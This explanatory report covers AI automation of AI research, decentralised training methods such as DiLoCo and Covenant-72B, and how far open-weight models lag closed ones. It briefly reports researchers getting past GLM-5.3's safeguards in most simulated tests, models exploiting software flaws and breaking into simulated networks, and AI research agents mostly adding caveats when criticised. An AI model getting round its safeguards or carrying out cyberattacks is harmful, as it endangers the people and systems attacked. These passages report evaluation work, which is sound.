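Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates the company's research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work is fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the ratings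 on internal records such as Slack messages, and that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

The share of work done by AI also doesn't show how much faster research gets done. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, estimates from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, a large gain, but possibly far short of eightfold. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

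### An outside test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

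The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They surveyed earlier work, repaired broken chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But they gave up promising ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

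Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so money wasn't the problem. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the work. Newer models may also do better. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. If most of it is improving a known score, which agents already do well, owning more chips helps a great deal.

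### What an individual can afford

Advocates of open research can reply that individuals can buy access to agents too. Lone researchers may even benefit most, because someone with good judgement but no engineers can now use an agent for the part of the work that agents did well in the NeurIPS test. The budget for that test was $500 a day, which many university groups could afford for a week.

Few outsiders could pay for this much agent use all year. At $600 a day and 250 working days, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would cost an outsider $150,000 a year, more than the average salary that Klyman and colleagues give for an American computer science professor. At $7,000 a day, it would cost $1.75 million. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its models. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost about $110 million a year even at $10 a day each.

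Single projects are more affordable. Anthropic agents working on a safety problem with a clear score closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. A gentic.news summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the cost of the agents' work at roughly $18,000, which a modest research grant could cover. Prices for a given quality of agent should also keep falling, though as they fall the companies will have better agents and more of them.

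Cheaper agents don't give outside researchers the chips to run a large test. A researcher whose idea looks good in a test on eight chips still needs someone with a cluster to find out whether it works in a frontier model, as Jordan needed Moonshot to test Muon at scale. A closed company can run that test itself and keep the result private.

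## Whether scattered computers can train a large model together

Researchers who can't get time on a company's cluster could try to build one from existing machines. Universities, small firms and owners of gaming computers have many chips between them, and decentralised training would use those chips together on one model. Merging the results is still the hard part, because the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre.

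### Why the chips normally sit side by side

In the usual arrangement, *data parallelism*, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of text. The machines then average their gradients, which have one number for every weight, so after every batch each machine has to send as much data as the model contains and receive the same amount.

In an example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), machines try to train DeepSeek's V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits for each of V3's 671 billion weights, with one transfer in each direction, a single exchange takes

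2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. If scattered computers exchanged data once per batch, they would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years. DeepSeek's own cluster finished training in under two months. Even with a gigabit connection, the exchanges would take about 300 years, so faster broadband isn't enough.

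### Many local steps, then one shared step

Google DeepMind researchers published a way round this in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), lets the machines train separately for a while between exchanges:

1. Every machine starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Machine r trains on its own share of the text for H ordinary steps, the *inner steps*, and ends up with weights θ_r.
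3. It calculates how far it has moved, Δ_r = θ − θ_r.
4. The machines exchange these moves and average them to get Δ.
5. They all take the same *outer step*, θ_new = θ − α × Δ, and begin again from there.

The number α sets how much of the average move to make. Suppose one weight starts at 2.0, and three machines take it to 1.8, 1.9 and 1.6. It has fallen by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, an average of 0.23, so with α = 1 all three machines restart from 1.77. The original DiLoCo also adds momentum to the outer step, which keeps the weights moving in directions that were consistent across recent rounds.

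Averaging models that trained apart for a whole run doesn't normally produce a good one, because each has ended up with a different arrangement of weights. DiLoCo brings the models back to a common starting point before they have drifted far apart. According to Epoch AI, its inventors went up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Each exchange is as large as before, but there are 500 times fewer of them, which reduces the 5,000 years to about ten.

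### Sending less each time

The machines can also send less data by quantising it, the same technique that lets people run large models on small machines. Using 4 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the traffic eightfold, which reduces the ten years to about 15 months.

Another method, *sparsification*, sends only the largest moves. On its own it would lose many small moves that add up over time, so each machine keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next round. This is *error feedback*:

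sent = compress(β × leftover + Δ)

new leftover = β × leftover + Δ − sent

The number β is a little below 1, so old leftovers gradually fade. Suppose a machine may send one number per round, and its moves for two weights are 0.9 and 0.3. It sends 0.9 and keeps 0.3. In the next round the moves are 0.2 and 0.3. With β = 0.95, adding the leftover raises the second to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585. This is larger than 0.2, so the machine sends it.

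In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods to train a model with 72 billion weights. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. This 146-fold reduction shrank a full update from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

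The machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, the figure was about 82%, with 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of exchange, even though its machines exchanged updates less often, after every 100 inner steps instead of every 30.

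Lidin and colleagues assume connections of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. At that upload speed, sending 2 gigabytes would take over two minutes, longer than the 70 seconds, so the real connections were probably faster. Each machine also has to download every other machine's update, about 40 gigabytes a round with 20 machines and 2,000 gigabytes with a thousand. A much larger network would need a different way of combining updates.

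Another variant, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the weights at a time while training continues on the rest. Epoch AI reports that this method, combined with sending values as 4-bit numbers, needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

### Splitting the model among machines

All these methods require every participant to hold a complete copy of the model. Covenant-72B's organisers expected each participant to bring a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Steffen Cruz points out in *Orion-100B* that such a machine costs about $50 an hour to rent. He works at Macrocosmos, a company with a rival method, but he is right that hardly any volunteers have one.

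The alternative is *pipeline parallelism*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so one machine can hold the first few layers, pass its intermediate results to a machine that holds the next few, and so on. The machines pass corrections back through the same chain. Each participant then needs only enough memory for a few layers.

The machines now have to communicate constantly rather than occasionally. But doubling the width of a model's layers only doubles the data sent between machines while quadrupling the calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the work as models grow. Pluralis Research, a company that specialises in this approach, also compresses the intermediate results by a factor of up to 100. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-weight model over the internet and a 7.5-billion-weight model on a network of volunteers.

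In 2026, Macrocosmos worked with a much larger model, of 100 billion weights, which it split into 16 stages. It ran three copies of the pipeline on 48 separate A100s, an older Nvidia chip that it rented for as little as $1.25 an hour each. By compressing the intermediate results 64-fold, it trained at about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach in one building.

Cruz calls this the largest run of its kind over the open internet, but it lasted about two days. Macrocosmos stopped it for cost reasons after 1.1 billion tokens. By DeepMind's scaling laws, a model of this size should be trained on about two trillion, which would take seven years at the reported 9,000 tokens per second. The chips were also in five American data centres rather than people's homes, and the company chose them for reliability. The run is good evidence that the method works at this size, but it doesn't show how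 good a finished model would be.

### Letting outsiders generate the attempts

Reinforcement learning, which laboratories use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning, is easier to spread across scattered computers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. The scattered computers can download the model, generate attempts and send them back as plain text, which is much smaller than a gradient.

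The outside machines need fresh copies of the weights now and then, and a 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 gigabytes. But they can keep working while the next version downloads, because the method can use attempts generated by a version two to five updates old.

Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. More than 800 machines generated the attempts. The organisers discarded groups in which every attempt scored the same, since there was nothing to learn from them. Each update therefore required more attempts, and the outside network did four times as much computing as the central machines that adjusted the weights.

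This is the closest AI training has come to Benkler's conditions, because the work splits into small independent pieces and the automatic checks take little compute. But somebody still has to supply the base model, and Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

### What it costs in quality

Machines that exchange updates less often learn a little less from the same amount of computing, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites measurements by Zachary Charles and colleagues in which going from one participant to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same harm, then with n participants

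compute needed, relative to one cluster ≈ 1.5^(log₈ n)

The formula implies that training needs 2.25 times as much compute with 64 participants and about 6 times as much with 10,000, so 10,000 scattered machines would achieve about as much as 1,700 in one building. That is a serious loss, but a tolerable one if the machines would otherwise sit idle. The figure for 10,000 is a guess, because the formula extrapolates from a measurement on eight participants.

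On Epoch AI's index of general capability, INTELLECT-1 scores about the same as a small Chinese coding model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. This rough comparison suggests that decentralised training did not make INTELLECT-1 much worse.

### How good the models are

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is the most impressive model trained this way and described in detail. The table compares it with two earlier training runs over the internet and two models trained on ordinary clusters. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice exam in many subjects, so guessing scores 25%. Consilience comes from the company Nous Research. LLM360's K2 is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The compute figures use the 6 × weights × tokens rule.

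| Model | Where it trained | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 approved machines | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
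| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU despite using about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, so a good score clearly takes more than compute. Covenant-72B matched K2 and Llama 2, both trained on ordinary clusters, on MMLU. It was slightly behind them on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible ending to an everyday description (80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2).

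The comparison with Llama 2 favors Covenant-72B more than it appears to, because Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and public collections of training text have improved a great deal since then. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for differences in data and method. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judges in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

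### How many people trained Covenant-72B

Clark puts the number at about 20, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* puts it at more than 70, on home internet connections.

Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 different participant IDs over the whole run. At any one time, an average of 24.4 were submitting updates and 16.9 of those updates counted, with a maximum of 20 per round. They treat 70 as a lower bound because an ID can change hands, but one owner could presumably also hold several IDs, which would make the true number of participants lower. It is much less plausible that participants used home connections, since few people keep eight B200s at home.

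About 17 large servers trained the model at any given moment. Unlike in earlier projects, the organisers hadn't chosen the servers' owners. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own tokens for AI work, and anybody with the right hardware could join. That invites cheating, because a participant could copy somebody else's update or send a useless one and still collect the tokens.

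The organisers scored participants' updates with a system called Gauntlet. It applies each update to the model and measures whether the prediction error falls on a small sample of text. It also compares how much the update helps on the participant's assigned text and on other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the participant probably didn't do the assigned work, so the update gets a negative score. Gauntlet then picks the best updates for the round and scales down any that are unusually large, so no single participant can dominate the average.

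### Large models and short runs

Announcements about decentralised training usually lead with the number of weights, which is a poor guide to how much training took place. The Macrocosmos model has more weights than Covenant-72B but received about 700 times less compute.

The same caution applies to a press release from 0G Labs (2026). The company claims that in July 2025 it trained a 107-billion-weight model over connections of 1 gigabit per second, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It published the release two weeks after Covenant-72B's announcement and presented its own model as the real record. It describes the underlying research as peer-reviewed but names only a preprint site as where it was published. 0G Labs also promised to retrain the model in public and release the weights this time, which would let outsiders check the claim.

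In May 2026 Chutes, another Bittensor project, demonstrated training a 176-billion-weight model on four machines, Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week*. That autumn Chutes presented a far smaller run, which trained an 8-billion-weight model on gaming cards for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). That cost is about a four-hundredth of Ai2's estimate for the main training run of Olmo 3.

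### What became of the trillion-weight run

Covenant-72B was announced in March 2026. The next month, the company that had organised it left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves took over the project, which became Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz reported a public commitment to train a trillion-weight model in mid-to-late May.

The models that followed were much smaller. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* describes a starting model of 0.9 billion weights on 13 April and an eventual goal of a trillion. The project had moved on to 3.3 billion weights by the end of the month, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. The summer's main result, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 8.6 billion. In late August the next model had 110 billion weights, and its page, under the Teutonic name, described them as random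 and not yet trained. The trillion-weight run had apparently not begun three months after its planned date.

Steeves had also given up on joint training. He thought the old system was too limited because everybody had to use the same hardware, so he replaced it with a contest. Entrants download the current best model, improve it however they like on their own machines and submit their version. If it beats the current best by a clear margin at predicting a test sample of text, it becomes the new best model. Under the original rules, its owner then collects all the project's payments until somebody beats it.

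The contest avoids the bandwidth problem because participants only occasionally need to download or upload a whole model. It also lets people try many different ideas, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. But it doesn't pool the participants' compute. Between 2 June and 10 August the system ran 2,163 comparisons, and the challenger won 203 of them. More than 90% of the entries contributed nothing to the final model, though their makers may have learned from them.

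Dendrite Holdings reports that the resulting model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many weights. Nobody has independently reproduced this score. The model's page doesn't identify the training data or show that anyone checked it for the test questions.

*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) also deals with a model of about a trillion weights, but that project uses Europe's public supercomputers, where the chips sit side by side.

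### Whether the networks can find enough chips

Slow connections probably won't stop decentralised training. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1's organisers could have trained a model eight times as large by using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them. A model that size should also be trained on eight times as much text, which would take 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while training continues might allow the model to double in size again, which would take another four times as much compute. Together, these changes would raise training compute from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, close to estimates for GPT-4. Covenant-72B combined several of these methods and lost less time to communication than INTELLECT-1, which supports Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI also expects good engineering to cope with mixed hardware, unreliable participants and cheating.

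Getting enough chips is harder. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier training had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and, Epoch AI estimates, close in 2031.

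The decentralised trend starts from tiny experiments, however, and nobody knows how large a network can get. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks as yardsticks. One is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulates how proteins move. At its peak in 2020, when people joined to help study the coronavirus, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a model like GPT-4 but not for a frontier model today. The comparison is generous because Folding@home's machines hardly had to communicate.

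Bitcoin has attracted about $30 billion of equipment by paying the owners in bitcoin to run it. Their chips can't train AI models, but Epoch AI points out that the same sum would build roughly a gigawatt of AI data centres, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been a frontier run when Epoch AI wrote. Bittensor tries to attract investment in the same way with its own tokens, but AI companies also pay for chips, so a network has to offer chip owners a better deal than those companies do.

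By these yardsticks, decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold. Epoch AI thinks this leaves room for three to six years of growth at the current rate, but a network growing 20-fold a year would reach even the 5,000-fold limit in under three years. By then, frontier training would have grown nearly 100-fold and would still be about 20 times ahead. If the decentralised networks grew more slowly, the frontier would be further ahead still, so they would not catch up this decade in either case.

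The world has more hardware than these figures imply. Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of them. Some of the rest must be idle at any moment. But most belong to companies that bought them for their own use or to rent out, and Epoch AI doubts that a decentralised project could get more than a fraction of them.

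The runs of 2026 give no reason to expect scattered computers to catch up with the frontier any sooner. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had some 16 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two models are thin evidence for a trend, but if compute had grown 20-fold a year, the increase would have been more than 50-fold. Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants at a time with eight chips each, or about 160 chips, while xAI's Colossus 2 cluster has 550,000, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The methods improved a good deal in 2026, but the number of machines using them did not grow nearly as much.

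Even a network that stays behind the frontier can add to the supply of open models without depending on one company's generosity, if it keeps releasing its weights as Covenant AI did. It also makes some regulation harder, because many proposals for controlling AI rely on watching large data centres, which are much easier to find than a few dozen servers in different countries. For now, the models that could escape such rules are far weaker than the ones regulators worry about most.

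### Large owners use the same methods

Google DeepMind invented DiLoCo and keeps developing it, mainly to connect its own data centres. A company that can't get enough electricity for a huge cluster in one place can divide a training run among several sites. The method works better for the company than for volunteers because the company doesn't have to rely on strangers or home broadband.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get without building new lines. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over such connections, because the groups of chips didn't have to stop and wait for one another.

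The new version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also copes better with broken hardware. In ordinary training, one failed chip can hold up all the others. In Decoupled DiLoCo, when one group of chips fails, the others carry on and the failed group rejoins later. In simulations with many failures, it spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism. It needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, instead of 198, to link eight data centres.

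In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.4% with conventional training to 64.1%. Douillard adds that Google can combine older and newer chips in one run, so it can keep using hardware it might otherwise have retired or left idle. Volunteers hoped to use spare chips in much the same way, but Google has far more of them.

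## How quickly capability passes from the leading laboratories to open models

Decentralised networks are too far behind the frontier to supply the strongest open models, so anyone who wants one has to wait for a well-funded laboratory to train it and publish the weights. In 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly two to eight months behind closed ones, depending on which models and abilities researchers compared.

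### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding when closed models first reached an open-weight model's score on some test. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests). That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it was released.

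Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI made this kind of comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, they re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. By this standard, open models were four months behind on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

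The 5% rule is generous, since an open model can count as having caught up even when it is probably worse. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points between the best open models and the frontier also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it rises 8 points in about seven months.

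The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It is shortest when an open model is released and grows until a better one appears. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released the first closed model with an equal score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If laboratories released an open model every 90 days, each 64 days behind on release, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days.

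Estimates of one model's lag also depend on which closed model it is compared with. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's largest Llama 3.1, matched GPT-4. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind, because he measures how long closed models had been at Llama's own level, which on his index was the level of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

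### Cyber skills and other abilities

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for cyber skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 from five months earlier.

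AISI also tested the models on breaking into a simulated company network, an attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It's also hard to tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

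AISI concludes that open models trail the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They warn against applying the figure to other abilities, or assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

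CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found a longer lag of about eight months for V4-Pro. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions the developers could not have seen. Barry used an index of cyber tests to assess the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
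| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, index of many benchmarks | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

The lag grew slightly across many benchmarks but shrank on cyber tasks, so the overall trend isn't clear. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months for Chinese models, because the US has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories have made their models harder to copy. Z.ai has reportedly already delayed releases for lack of chips.

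### One improvement, two effects

Even without copying, a laboratory with a small budget can eventually train a model as good as an old frontier one, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

A given level of AI performance costs less to reach as chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need fewer computing operations. For image recognition, Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that operations per dollar doubled every two years and that better methods halved the operations needed every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given level of performance about 3.6-fold a year. The actual cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in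 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Falling costs have an *access effect*, which lets more people reach an old level of capability, and a *performance effect*, which lets everyone reach a higher level for the same money. Suppose that a tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to a model's score, and that the cost of any given score falls fourfold a year. Everybody then gains about 6 points a year without spending more:

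| Year | Company ($1 billion) | Smaller firm ($10 million) | University group ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 96 | 76 | 56 |
| 5 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 8 | 138 | 118 | 98 |

If a useful ability appears at 96 points, the company has it after one year, the firm after a little over four, and the university group before the end of the eighth. All three then have it, but the company is still 20 points ahead of the firm and 40 ahead of the university group.

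Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to widen in practice, because the richest companies keep raising their budgets. If the company in the example multiplied its spending by 3.1 each year, it would be about 45 points ahead of the firm after five years instead of 20. However, the gap can close if extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would be of little use. If performance above 110 points didn't matter in the example, the company would reach that level in just over three years and the firm would reach it about three years later.

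### Why open models arrive so soon

The example assumes that everybody trains their own models and learns about better methods at the same time. The lag then depends only on how much each can spend:

lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls fourfold each year, a firm with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be log 100 ÷ log 4 = 3.3 years behind. Open models do much better than this. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of the compute behind GPT-5. At a fourfold yearly saving, Moonshot should have needed about 21 months to match GPT-5, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which had taken some 86 times as much compute.

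The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but only a very large error in them could explain the difference. Cheaper training alone probably can't account for a lag of a few months, so open laboratories must also be using compute more efficiently than average or getting something from the leaders.

A leading laboratory can share its capability immediately by publishing the weights of its best model, but it has commercial reasons not to. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later. In Epoch AI's table, gpt-oss-120b is 9 points below GPT-5, a gap equal to more than half a year of progress at the frontier.

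Published methods help too, as DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 did. But Google DeepMind reportedly delays strategic papers by six months, which is longer than the lag in several of the estimates above. An open laboratory that is only four months behind must have discovered its newest methods independently or learned them from something other than papers delayed this long.

Some of that knowledge comes with new staff. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues already considered this the main way efficiency improvements spread. Researchers rarely publish failed approaches, so a new hire who knows of one can save the employer a costly experiment. Thieves could also transfer the capability in a day by copying a closed model's weights, but they would have little reason to share them.

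### Distillation

An open laboratory can also learn from a closed model just by asking it questions. In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 8% after "The capital of Australia is", the student learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake, which it couldn't learn from a single correct sentence. Customers of a closed model usually get only the finished text, so they train the student on the answers that pass a check.

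In tests at Berkeley in 2023, models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up mostly its style. Copying works better when the answers include worked reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, and the models became far better at mathematics and coding. If each example had 5,000 tokens and a closed company charged $15 per million tokens, a competitor could buy that many examples for $60,000, far less than the cost of training the model that produced them.

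In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation is behind their progress. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders can't check its records. Even accurate records would show how many answers someone collected but not how much those answers improved another model. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, companies that object to distillation usually complain that it breaks their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights.

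The weaknesses of open models offer some indirect evidence of distillation. The British and American testing institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this gap. If Moonshot relied on closed models' answers to train K3, the model would have learned little about the cyber tasks that closed models refuse to do. But Moonshot may simply have put less work into cyber skills.

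Closed laboratories are making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies are hiding more of their models' reasoning from customers. If distillation matters a great deal to open models, their lag should start to grow. There is no sign of this yet, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, though Moonshot may have done much of the training before the new defences were in place.

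### Why the measured lag can mislead

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag could be longer than the estimates. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. If tuning adds 3 points to an open model's index score without making it more useful, the estimated lag is about two and a half months too short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also puts open models about seven months behind on a less familiar test, which uses questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

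The second reason is that closed companies don't always release their best models. If a company finishes a model three months before customers can use it, an open model that is four months behind the public release is seven months behind the company. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the typical delay, and it may change as companies grow more cautious or use new models more in their own research.

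The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models of all ages on one fixed set. People design each benchmark around what models of its time can do, so old tests become too easy to separate the best models and new ones are too hard to separate the early ones. The lag also varies by skill, even for the newest models. Kimi K3 trailed badly on browser flaws, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web page interfaces.

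The estimates can also overstate the lag, because a laboratory may launch a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights 11 days later. Raschka counts 95 days up to the publication of the weights, so Moonshot had reached that level of capability after about 84 days. According to @IT, the research firm RedMonk found that delays between launch and the release of weights are getting longer overall, and that the reasons for them are shifting from safety checks to business.

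The lag can also overstate how long the public waits when companies reserve an ability for selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex cyberattacks without human help, and gave it only to trusted defenders. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this work. Anyone could download the model, and the researchers got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Many people may therefore have first gained this ability from an open model, although Anthropic had reached it months earlier.

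### Having a model and running it

A person can download a large model without being able to use it. Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). At 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per processor = 17.5, so 18 processors
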